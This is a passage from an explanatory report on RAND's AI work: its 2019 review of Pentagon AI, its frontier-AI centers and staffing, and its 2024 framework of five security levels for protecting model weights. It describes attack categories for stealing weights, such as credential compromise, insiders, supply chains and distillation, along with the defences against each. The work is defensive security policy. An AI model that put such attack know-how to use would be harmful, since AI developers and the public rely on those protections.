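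Tarraf and colleagues offered two remedies. The larger change would give the JAIC authority over the armed services' AI budgets and staff. This would probably require Congress to act, and it would run against a 2018 reform in which Congress moved power over weapons buying from the Pentagon's central offices back to the services. The smaller change would strengthen an AI office in each service and bring the heads of those offices together in a council under the JAIC's director. In either case, they recommended that the JAIC and the services' AI offices each write a five-year plan with measurable goals, and that the JAIC regularly review AI spending across the department and hold a technical workshop for the people running its AI projects.

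On adoption, the team found that the people who build AI seldom talk to those who will use it. It recommended closer contact from the start, for instance through experimental military units that try out prototypes and report back.

The department managed its data poorly. Its systems discarded information that might have been useful later, and offices were reluctant to share what they had, some for security reasons and some because holding data gave them influence. Records were often hard to interpret. An Army database might give the number of tanks at a base without indicating whether the figure covers working tanks, tanks assigned to one unit, or every tank there. Contractors who processed military data sometimes left it unclear who owned the result. RAND advised the department to treat data as a critical resource, collecting it systematically and sharing it more widely under proper protection.

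Innovation suffered from short research projects, inflexible funding, and purchasing procedures that put off startups. The only recommendation aimed directly at outside innovation was to release selected data sets for other researchers to work on. That would help, but none of the report's 11 recommendations deals directly with purchasing rules, even though interviewees had identified them as a major obstacle.

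The Pentagon had no consistent way to identify its AI specialists, let alone plan their careers. Specialists in industry expected to change roles or employers every two to four years. RAND therefore recommended making it easier for AI specialists to move between civilian, reserve and active-duty posts, and in and out of the department, instead of trying to keep them for life.

### The Pentagon's AI offices after 2019

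Dana Deasy, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, called the report "a thorough and thoughtful critique", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. Deasy planned to consider it alongside studies by the national commission on AI and the advisory committee that was drafting ethical principles, so RAND can't claim sole credit for what followed.

The defense act for fiscal year 2021 required the JAIC to report to the deputy secretary of defense and gave it a board of advisors, according to the American Institute of Physics. The center had previously been under Deasy's office. The change gave it the visibility RAND wanted, but reporting to a higher official does not by itself give it control over the services' budgets.

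RAND's team expected the JAIC to remain the center of the effort for ten years or more. In 2022 the Pentagon replaced it with the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which also reported to the deputy secretary. In November 2023 the CDAO issued a strategy that replaced the 2018 one. It later added a yearly check on whether the strategy needed revision. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, had recommended such a check and considers that recommendation met. Progress on talent was slower. In September 2025, almost six years after RAND's report, GAO still listed as open its recommendation that the department set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce.

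In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering, so the office no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary. A new strategy, issued in January 2026, calls for an "AI first" fighting force, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published that October. The strategy also sets new development timelines and requires the department to measure how AI affects its missions, which partly addresses RAND's complaint about missing measures. It requires the department to use models without usage policies that might restrict lawful military applications.

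### Matheny's testimony in 2023

RAND's president had meanwhile put a different set of concerns to Congress. Testifying to a Senate subcommittee that April, Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, proposed four groups of actions for the Pentagon:

- Keep cyber defenses and red teams up to date with AI, including its possible use to develop cyber weapons automatically.
- Keep advanced AI from hostile users, through export controls on chips, identity checks on cloud customers, security rules for AI developers, and compulsory reporting of large computing clusters, training runs and models.
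- Collect more intelligence on foreign AI organizations, and bring in private-sector experts on short appointments.
- Fund ambitious research on safeguards built into chips and on general methods for evaluating AI before its release.

Tarraf and colleagues had treated AI mainly as something for the military to adopt, while Matheny treated it as a technology that companies control and that an enemy might steal or misuse. Both see a need for better testing and for experts who can move in and out of government. But Matheny's testimony is only three pages long and is not a research publication. He suggests reporting thresholds, such as clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, without explaining how he arrived at them.

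### The 2026 review by Congress's auditors

Congress has since given the Pentagon itself some of the work of assessing military AI. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the models the Pentagon uses and a committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI and artificial general intelligence.

The Senate Armed Services Committee turned to GAO for an outside view. GAO works for Congress, so the office under review did not hire it. Its October 2026 review looked at "Responsible AI", the department's program for making its systems safe and trustworthy, and therefore covers ethical principles, which RAND had to leave out of its 2019 study.

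Some of the weaknesses are nevertheless known. The program's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the review. Four parts of the department said a working council could have helped with problems they had during that gap. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the program's 2022 plan were still incomplete. The office had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February, a figure also reported in Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

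GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Nine had set up oversight bodies or taken steps to do so. Respondents for four of the projects said that no requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Air Force complained that companies reveal too little about the data and algorithms in their proprietary models, which is a newer form of the contractor problem that RAND had described. GAO does not generalize from the ten projects because they can't represent the 378 uses of AI that the department had counted by February 2026.

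The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. But GAO reported that the CDAO was unlikely to fill the vacant posts while it was reorganizing.

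## The centers RAND built for frontier AI after 2022

While the Pentagon struggled to staff its AI offices, RAND set up its own research centers on frontier AI. They opened after RAND gained a president who had worried about dangerous technology for most of his career. RAND's earlier AI studies had come from different parts of the organization, often at the request of a military client. The new centers use donors' money to study many questions of their own choosing.

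### Jason Matheny's arrival in 2022

Jason Matheny became RAND's sixth president on 5 July 2022, according to RAND (2022), after a search that considered nearly 200 people. He came from the White House, where he had led policy on technology and national security. Before that, he was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He had also directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops new technology for the US intelligence agencies.

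Matheny's concern with catastrophe began with biology. He was working on an HIV prevention program in India when scientists announced that they had made the polio virus in a test tube, and he feared that someone would eventually rebuild smallpox the same way. He wrote to Andrew Marshall, who by then ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, and Marshall introduced him to national security.

In RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), published a month after he started, Matheny listed preventing technological disaster among his priorities. He pointed out that making a new virus from scratch costs about $100,000, while developing a vaccine costs more than $1 billion. The comparison is rough, because the smaller sum doesn't cover finding a virus that would cause a pandemic. But it helps explain why RAND's new centers studied AI and biology together. Matheny sees both as fields where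 an attacker may get ahead of any defense.

Matheny was more specific in a June 2023 interview, which Schneider and Hauser (2023) published that December as *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy*. Asked what he would study if he could run a small research team for a year, he chose guardrails for AI and synthetic biology, comparable to those that let countries use nuclear energy without building nuclear weapons.

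Several of the people who built the centers also came from government. The most prominent was Jeff Alstott, whose career resembles Matheny's. According to SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a conference biography, he managed IARPA research programs on subjects including AI and biosecurity, then worked on technology policy at the National Security Council and the White House science office. His Cambridge doctorate was on complex networks. A podcast note, ChinaTalk's *RAND's Jeff Alstott on How Facts Can Shape Tech Policymaking*, calls him "the fairy godfather of DC AI policy". In April 2025 he was both directing a RAND center and running a technology forecasting program at the National Science Foundation.

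### TASP and the Meselson Center

RAND created two centers for this work, the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) and the Meselson Center. Alstott was TASP's founding director. TASP studied how powerful technologies with both civilian and military uses, above all AI and biotechnology, change the competition between states and the threats they face. The Meselson Center worked on reducing risks from biological threats and emerging technologies. It is named after Matthew Meselson, a biologist who urged the Nixon administration to support a ban on biological weapons.

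Both centers appear to date from 2023. RAND's job advert *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*, which Jobera's *11 open positions* (2026) lists as open in early May 2026, says they started less than three years earlier. In June 2023, Matheny mentioned that RAND had just invited applications for a fellowship in technology and security policy. The Global and Emerging Risks division is probably about as old, since RAND calls the two its "inaugural centers".

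Sella Nevo was directing the Meselson Center by August 2024, when he discussed the theft of AI models in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He came from Google, where he led a team that used machine learning to forecast floods, and he had taught information security and applied ethics at Tel Aviv University. The job advert describes TASP as the center for AI policy and Meselson as the center for both biosecurity and AI security. Nevo's expertise in security may explain why AI security was grouped with biosecurity rather than with AI policy.

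By the spring of 2026 the two centers had merged and had about 75 full-time staff, less than 4 percent of RAND's workforce. The merged center is still small compared with RAND's older defense and health research.

### Fellowships and short appointments

RAND recruited many of these people for limited terms. Matheny told Schneider that fellows could choose how to use about 80 percent of their time and would spend the rest on analysis for policymakers, such as an assistant secretary of defense. He also said that early RAND wanted very able researchers to work on practical problems but had to give them room for basic research to attract them.

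An undated listing, *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, invited applications from people ranging from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. Fellowships lasted one year, with a possible extension of up to two more, and fellows could work full-time or part-time, at a RAND office or from home. The 2026 version, *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, gives a typical term of six months, renewable for up to three years, and a stipend of $40,000 to $200,000 for fellows in the United States. It requires applicants to be able to hold a security clearance. These 2026 details come from a summary written by an AI system and may be imprecise.

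Both listings appeared on a website of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Parts of the movement give priority to catastrophic risks from AI. Nevo also has a background in the movement. In an older forum profile, under the username sella, he describes himself as the founder of Effective Altruism Israel and a co-founder of Probably Good, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The movement was an obvious place to recruit people who already knew the subject when few universities taught it. But recruits from one movement are also likely to share assumptions about which dangers matter most, and they will seldom question those assumptions in one another.

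RAND's adverts for staff raise a similar concern. In *Technical AI Policy Research Scientist*, an advert from 2025, RAND offered one-year appointments at TASP, renewable for up to three years, and said the short term was meant to create "the urgency needed to drive ambitious change". This wording is in some tension with RAND's policy of not advocating for particular outcomes. RAND also required applicants to understand "the importance of powerful AI systems" for national security. That is reasonable for a center on this subject, but it probably deters people who think AI's importance is exaggerated, and a research group benefits from having a few of them.

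Short terms let engineers join without giving up a career in industry, and they let RAND change its mix of skills as the technology changes. But a fellow who leaves after six months can't build up the deep knowledge of a client's problems that RAND's long government contracts allow.

### Why a think tank needed engineers

The 2025 advert was for people who could build quantitative models, write code and follow technical developments, including data center construction, AI chip production and new model releases. Experience at a frontier AI company was welcome but not required, and applicants could submit a code sample. The salary range was $115,400 to $246,600.

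These skills matter for export controls, for example. An official deciding whether to restrict a chip needs to know how much computing power it would give the buyer, and whether a chip just outside the limit could do the same job. An analyst without technical training would have to get the answer from someone else, most likely the chipmaker, which loses sales if the restriction goes ahead. RAND's own engineers can estimate this independently and notice when a company's figures are implausible.

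Engineers also changed how RAND gathers evidence. Tarraf and colleagues learned about military AI mostly from interviews for the 2019 assessment of the Pentagon, but staff at the new centers can test AI models themselves. Another RAND job advert, *Biosecurity Research Resident, AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes a team that designs and runs evaluations of chatbots and specialized biological software to find abilities that matter to national security.

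### The merger into RAND CAST

On 1 October 2025 the two centers merged to form the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (RAND CAST), with Nevo as founding director. RAND said the merger would combine policy analysis with technical expertise. The centers' subjects had always overlapped, since TASP's included biotechnology and Meselson's included AI, and either center could have studied how chatbots might help someone build a biological weapon.

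Nevo sees the center as a link between technologists, national security officials and policymakers. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), he called it "pivotal in recent years to U.S. policy, to lab security", but he directs the center, so the claim needs checking against individual studies. He also said he considered cyberattacks the most imminent danger from AI because he expected attackers to benefit from new models sooner than defenders.

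CAST listed eight research areas in 2026:

- **AI security:** protecting frontier AI systems from theft and attack, and assessing what such systems can do in cyber operations.
- **AIxBio:** the risks that arise where AI meets biotechnology. This area includes Canary, a joint initiative with the evaluator METR.
- **Compute:** how much processing power frontier AI needs, and how governments can use control over it as a tool of policy.
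- **AI and energy:** the electricity that AI requires and what follows from that demand.
- **Technology policy and governance:** specific legal and policy options for governments.
- **Bioresilience:** how society can detect and withstand a biological catastrophe.
- **Mirror biology:** how to avoid the creation of "mirror life", a potential form of life built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms, which might endanger people, animals and plants.
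- **AI analysts:** AI systems that would do the center's own research.

Some of this work has little to do with AI. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND report from before the merger, considered three imagined pathogens: one that spreads very fast, one that spreads widely before anyone has symptoms, and one that multiplies in the environment. The team recommended larger stocks of respirators and air cleaners for the first two. It recommended research for the third, on sealed structures where people could live for a long time. These measures protect people whether or not the pathogen's maker used AI, which is useful when experts disagree about how much AI helps someone make a pathogen.

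### Automated analysts

The "AI analysts" project is meant to carry out CAST's research "at machine speed and scale". Matheny had been interested in the idea for some time. In the June 2023 interview, he said RAND was making sure all its staff were trained in large language models, and that the models already helped with literature reviews and with judging whether an unfamiliar field deserved a closer look. Researchers still had to check the citations, because the models sometimes made them up.

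Models have improved greatly since then, and a center that must keep up with them has good reason to use them. But RAND's claim to quality depends on people who read a draft, object to weak arguments and put their names to the review. If automated analysts produced ten times as many drafts, RAND would need far more reviewers, or each reviewer would have less time per draft. Automated analysts could also create a conflict of interest, because one built on a company's model might be asked to assess that company's products or the rules that govern them. A bias in the model could be harder to detect than one in a human author, who can at least disclose an employer.

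### The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI

A separate center in the same division, directed by Joel Predd, studies the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or how AGI might change relations between states. CAST concentrates on the technology, its security and the policies that apply to it. The two centers' work overlaps because any forecast of AGI's effect on the balance of power depends on who can get the chips and who can steal the models.

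The rest of the division also reflects interests Matheny brought with him. RAND lists a forecasting initiative, and at IARPA he had overseen an experiment in which tens of thousands of people predicted world events. RAND also lists a China Research Center, led by Jude Blanchette. In 2023 Matheny complained that RAND had only about 30 China specialists, while its Soviet program had almost 100 specialists at its height. He named a lack of flexible funding as one obstacle.

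### Moves between RAND, government and AI companies

The division's leaders have mostly come from government. Jim Mitre, who led it until January 2026, had spent more than a decade in senior posts at the Pentagon, where he advised the deputy secretary on data and AI and was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy. On 12 January he became RAND's chief research officer, responsible for all its research in the United States (RAND, 2026). Matan Chorev took over the division on 12 March (RAND, 2026). He had been a deputy head of the State Department's policy planning staff and joined RAND a year before his appointment.

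According to the 2025 advert for technical researchers, former staff have also gone to the National Security Council, the Commerce Department, Congress, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the official AI bodies of the European Union and Britain. The advert gives no names or dates, so it doesn't show whether any of them went on to make decisions about a subject they had studied at RAND.

Such moves help research reach the people who can use it, and RAND presents them as an attraction of the job. The prospect of a job at an AI company could also make a researcher on a one-year contract reluctant to publish something that would annoy that company, even though AI companies provide very little of RAND's revenue. RAND screens its projects for conflicts of interest, but it would have difficulty accounting for jobs that haven't been offered yet.

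As of December 2026, Matheny still leads RAND, with Mitre as chief research officer and Chorev as head of the division. Predd directs the AGI center and Nevo directs CAST. According to RAND's *Staff*, Nevo's associate director, Bill Zito, also heads AI policy. Erich Devendorf leads the work on AI security, Steph Guerra on AI and biology, and Henry Willis on biological risk and resilience. Alstott is not listed among the center's leaders.

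## Securing AI Model Weights: the 2024 report and its five security levels

Before he took charge of CAST, Nevo was the lead author of *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which lists the ways an attacker could steal a frontier model's weights and proposes five levels of protection, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now refer to these levels in their safety policies, and press reports in December 2026 used them to grade the security of Anthropic and OpenAI.

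Nevo wrote the report with Jeff Alstott, three other RAND researchers and Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. Such a company stands to gain if AI developers spend more on security, but the two peer reviewers came from RAND and CNAS. Gifts to RAND funded the report. RAND had published an interim version as a working paper in 2023, with Jason Matheny among its five authors.

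The team wanted developers and officials to mean the same thing when they talked about security. General frameworks, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's, let each organization decide what protection it needs. That works well enough when a breach would mostly hurt the organization itself. But if a stolen model could endanger the public, officials need to know whether a company that claims strong security means it can stop a hobbyist or a foreign intelligence service.

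### Why the report concentrates on weights

A thief might want a developer's code, its training data, the design of its model (the architecture) or the weights. RAND's team chose the weights partly because producing them requires paying for everything else, including the training. The report cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals only the code or the data still has to pay for training, while someone who steals the weights needs only the architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. The report put the cost of running it at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

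Weights are also easier to guard than a model's architecture or training data. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a company has a fair chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them out of its systems. Many employees use the weights but few need to read them in full, so a company can put them behind a narrow software interface that lets people run the model without copying it. An architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many employees have to know it, while training data often comes from the public web.

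RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked permanently. It cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

The case for putting weights first is weaker if a model's value depends on what surrounds it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes this point about models that speed up AI research. Google expects the acceleration to come from several models built into a company's working methods, so a thief who has only the weights would gain less. RAND's team acknowledged that code, data and architecture also need protection, but left them out of the report, along with tampering with a model, misuse by paying customers, and how governments could help.

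### Interviews and scoring

The main evidence came from interviews with 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives the number as 31):

- 8 senior information security staff at frontier AI companies
- 6 other senior staff at those companies
- 6 government national security staff who specialize in information security
- 6 prominent experts from the information security industry
- 4 independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organizations
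- 2 specialists in insider threats

So 18 of the 32 worked or had worked for the kind of organization the report advises. They knew the systems and how strict security would burden their colleagues.

The team compiled a list of attack vectors, the ways someone could reach and steal the weights, and looked for evidence that each had succeeded against a real system. It also included vectors that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and vectors that several experts said had been used but for which no public evidence existed. Readers can't check that last kind of claim, but excluding it would probably have been worse, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

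The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each type of attacker. In later rounds, the team showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections. Finally, it held workshops where experts could argue in person. The team disregarded estimates that known cases contradicted.

### Five kinds of attacker

RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and protection by security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each security level should stop attackers in the category with the same number. The budgets and staff sizes given for each category are rough upper limits for a single operation.

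| Attacker and matching level | Typical attacker | Staff and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random | One person for several days | $1,000 |
| OC2, SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person for several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3, SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten people for several months | $1 million |
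| OC4, SL4 | State-backed groups and intelligence agencies on standard operations | 100 people for a year | $10 million |
| OC5, SL5 | The most capable states on their few top-priority operations | 1,000 people for years | $1 billion |

States appear in the top two rows because the same agency can put far more effort into some targets than others. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A top-priority operation could cost several times as much as training GPT-4. A state would have reason to pay that much if it lacked the chips or expertise to train a comparable model itself.

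A single scale hides differences between attackers. A criminal gang and an angry employee both count as OC3, though the gang has to break in and the employee already has access. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, and SL3 includes the measures needed for both.

RAND defines each of the first four levels as a system that can "likely" stop the attacker matched to that level. It defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

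### Nine categories of attack

The report sorts its 38 vectors into nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | General idea |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting flaws in software |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Obtaining or misusing an employee's login |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Defeating the system that decides who may enter |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy or entrance |
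| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attacking machine learning software, or imitating a model from its outputs |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, or reaching computers that are cut off from the internet |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Getting at the machines in person, up to a military takeover |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through a supplier of equipment, software or services |
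| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing, pressuring or planting people |

Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its model because an employee took a bribe or forgot about an old copy on a less secure server.

The AI-specific category includes distillation, training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which has become a matter of public dispute since the report appeared. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI said that China-based AI companies were distilling American frontier models, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). Distillation doesn't require access to the weights, so guarding and encrypting them doesn't prevent it. The developer has to notice suspicious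 patterns in customers' queries, which is difficult when millions of customers use the product legitimately.

### From feasibility scores to security levels

Each vector has a score from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each of the five kinds of attacker. The score estimates how likely a single operation by that route is to get the attacker closer to the weights, against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. It also reflects whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. A high score doesn't mean that the attacker would end up with the model, since a theft usually takes several steps.

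RAND used the scores to assign each defense to a security level. A defense against a given vector goes into the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on that vector. Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for OC1 through OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company needs to defend against these eight only if it is worried about states, not just criminals.

The four attack vectors in the unauthorized code category range from flaws that the software's maker has already fixed to a ready supply of "zero-days", flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. An OC1 amateur can use ready-made tools to look for old flaws that a company has failed to patch, so even SL1 calls for fairly frequent software updates. An OC2 professional has more time and skill, so SL2 calls for more frequent updates and a program that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Defenders must assume that an OC3 attacker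 may have a zero-day, which updates can't stop, so SL3 relies on exposing less software and on a second layer of defense. OC4 attackers have many zero-days, so SL4 requires a security team that can find such flaws itself. OC5 attackers can tailor their research to one company, so SL5 adds an ongoing search for critical flaws and completely disconnects the stored weights from outside networks.

### What each level demands

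SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as requiring two or more proofs of identity at login and giving employees access only to what they need. RAND advises companies at this stage to buy established security products, because ones built in-house are more likely to introduce new flaws.

SL2 applies the same basic measures everywhere. The company encrypts the weights, keeps them only on servers, tracks every copy and pays outsiders to test its defenses. SL2 offers no protection against insiders, though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at this stage.

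Insiders become a central concern at SL3. The company lets fewer people access the weights, and only through an interface designed to prevent copying. It also checks its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

At SL4 the company protects critical points with hardware instead of trusting software. One measure is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the system. If a model's weights took up two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to get them out. Another is confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data even while a processor is working on it. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use. The company also vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity, and lets its security team refuse compromises that other departments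 want.

SL3 has two independent layers of security, SL4 has four, and SL5 has eight. At SL5, any weights not being used to serve customers are kept on a completely isolated network, nobody approaches them unsupervised, and the company develops its own critical software and hardware or buys them from an extremely reliable source.

RAND stated that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". Its team didn't think standard products and practices could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. But developers make money by serving models over the internet, which they can't do from an isolated network. RAND recommended a new kind of device that would hold the weights and release only the model's answers. Companies would also have to rethink how they build data centers, which could take years. Reaching full SL5 would probably also require help from the national security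 community, presumably because only intelligence agencies know in detail how the best attackers work.

The team left out measures that needed novel research or might prove infeasible, so most of the work required is development and engineering. Researchers at RAND and elsewhere have since worked on designs for SL5 data centers.

### Weaknesses of the scale

The feasibility scores are approximate averages of expert opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. The report describes them as a conceptual "center of mass". An average score of 3 could mean that every expert said 3, or that half said 1 and half said 5. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the tentative scores they saw in later rounds may have influenced their answers.

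The experts agreed most about amateurs and criminals and least about states, where good estimates would be most useful. They disagreed fundamentally about the upper security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered limits on how fast data can leave the system an extremely useful defense with little effect on normal work, while others thought they would seriously harm legitimate use and still not stop a thief. The SL1 and SL2 measures therefore have something close to a professional consensus behind them, but those for SL4 and SL5 are better read as one team's reasonable compromise.

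Scores for a single operation can also understate the risk to a company that faces many. If each of ten independent attempts has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. The report warns about this in general terms, but the levels don't account for how often a company is attacked.

AI may also be changing what a given attacker can do. RAND ranks attackers largely by money, staff and existing infrastructure, and its scores describe what was feasible in 2024. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse of the company's own models, found that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets "with fewer resources". A small group with good AI tools might now manage what RAND expected only from a crime syndicate. Defenders have the same tools, so the levels may not be too low overall, but checking this would require redoing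 the scoring.

RAND also assumed that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. A company whose own government is willing to use force or spying at home would find its weights much harder to protect than the levels imply.

Finally, the scale does not apply to models whose developers publish the weights. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are public. Guarding the original copy then serves no purpose. This matters because, according to the overview *Securing AI from exfiltration*, most of the known Chinese frontier models are open. Protecting an American model therefore keeps a dangerous ability out of circulation only while no open model has it.

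### How AI companies use the levels

RAND designed the levels to fit the safety policies that AI companies were starting to publish. In those policies, the companies said that more dangerous models needed better security, but they hadn't specified concrete measures. They have since adopted RAND's terms more readily than its lists of measures.

Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels for dangerous capabilities to its framework in a February update. In the April 2026 version, "security level N" means protection generally in line with RAND's SL of the same number. In a footnote, Google says it is referring to RAND's "security goals and principles", not the concrete measures, and quotes RAND's statement that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". That is a fair reading of the report, but it lets Google decide what counts as reaching a level.

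For models that could cause severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, Google recommends what it calls Security Level 2+, which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It argues that the groups who would gain most from an AI model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are unlikely to have the OC3 capabilities to steal one. This argument has a gap, because a more capable thief could steal the model and leak it to those groups. Google recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for models that could fully replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities.

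These recommendations are for the whole industry. Google can accept a lower level of security if it judges that level adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the 2+ standard but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, recommends "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI. This is one of its recommendations for all developers, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic's own plans are less specific, and include keeping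 its protections at least as strong as they are now and funding "moonshot" research on stopping the best-resourced attackers.

Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The company now argues that some commitments make sense only if its rivals match them. As part of its case for not making a binding promise, it also cited RAND's finding that SL5 is currently impossible, as Blockchain News reported. RAND had presented that finding as a reason to start investing early.

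Anthropic's label for its current protections, ASL-3, is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. SL3 is supposed to handle insider threats, whereas in May 2025 Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come through customers who got around its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union, cites general information security standards and audits instead of RAND's scale. Several of its measures still resemble RAND's. OpenAI encrypts weights, requires more than one person to approve access, and limits the rate at which people can use the interface to unreleased models. The document doesn't name the attackers these measures should stop, so readers can't match them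 to a RAND level. OpenAI (2026) says a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. In that framework, a "High" rating for a dangerous capability triggers security controls, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

### The level companies have reached

No company publishes a full assessment of itself against RAND's scale, so outsiders have had to estimate. In *Security*, an undated talk, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4.

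On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported a similar but slightly worse assessment. Two people familiar with the matter placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser and an acknowledged contributor to RAND's report, said the companies could do much more and the government should require them to. Reuters could not confirm the newspaper's account.

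Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This seriously limits the assessments, because outsiders cannot see many of the SL3 measures, such as who can access the weights and how the company monitors them. "Securing AI Model Weights" describes judging real systems against the levels as challenging and even controversial.

The objection affects the exact grade more than the main conclusion. As Faisal recounts, Anthropic had said in a risk report that August that its security for models at least as capable as its Claude Opus 4 was not good enough. It excluded sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-days, from the scope of its current safeguards, and added that no other frontier developer could stop these attackers either.

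## Protecting research secrets and building secure data centers

A company could keep its model weights safe and still lose its lead if a rival learned how it had trained them. In 2026 RAND extended its security framework to cover this kind of knowledge. It also published a design for a data center meant to reach SL5, a security level it had said in 2024 was not yet possible.

### What an algorithmic insight is

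Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some, such as a better network design or a better way of choosing data, improve training. Others improve a model after its main training, or help a finished model run faster or reason better. The definition leaves out weights, raw data and methods that are already public.

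Insights are valuable because they substitute for computing power. Among language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is equivalent to getting nearly three times as much out of the same chips each year. A stolen training method is of little use without chips, data and skilled engineers, but unlike stolen weights, it can improve every later model.

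The report illustrates this with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks despite being trained with about a tenth of the compute and budget, partly thanks to better algorithms. (The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run.) This shows that good ideas can make up for a shortage of chips. It is weaker evidence that secrecy works, because DeepSeek's engineers developed at least some of the methods themselves, and security can't prevent independent discovery.

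### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but an insight is spread across code, laptops, documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Some of the most valuable insights are also very compact. Workshop participants said an idea like the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, could leak in a conversation at a party. RAND's team saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend.

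Outsiders can also infer some insights from a product. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before it answers, its rivals know that the approach works, however well the company guards the details.

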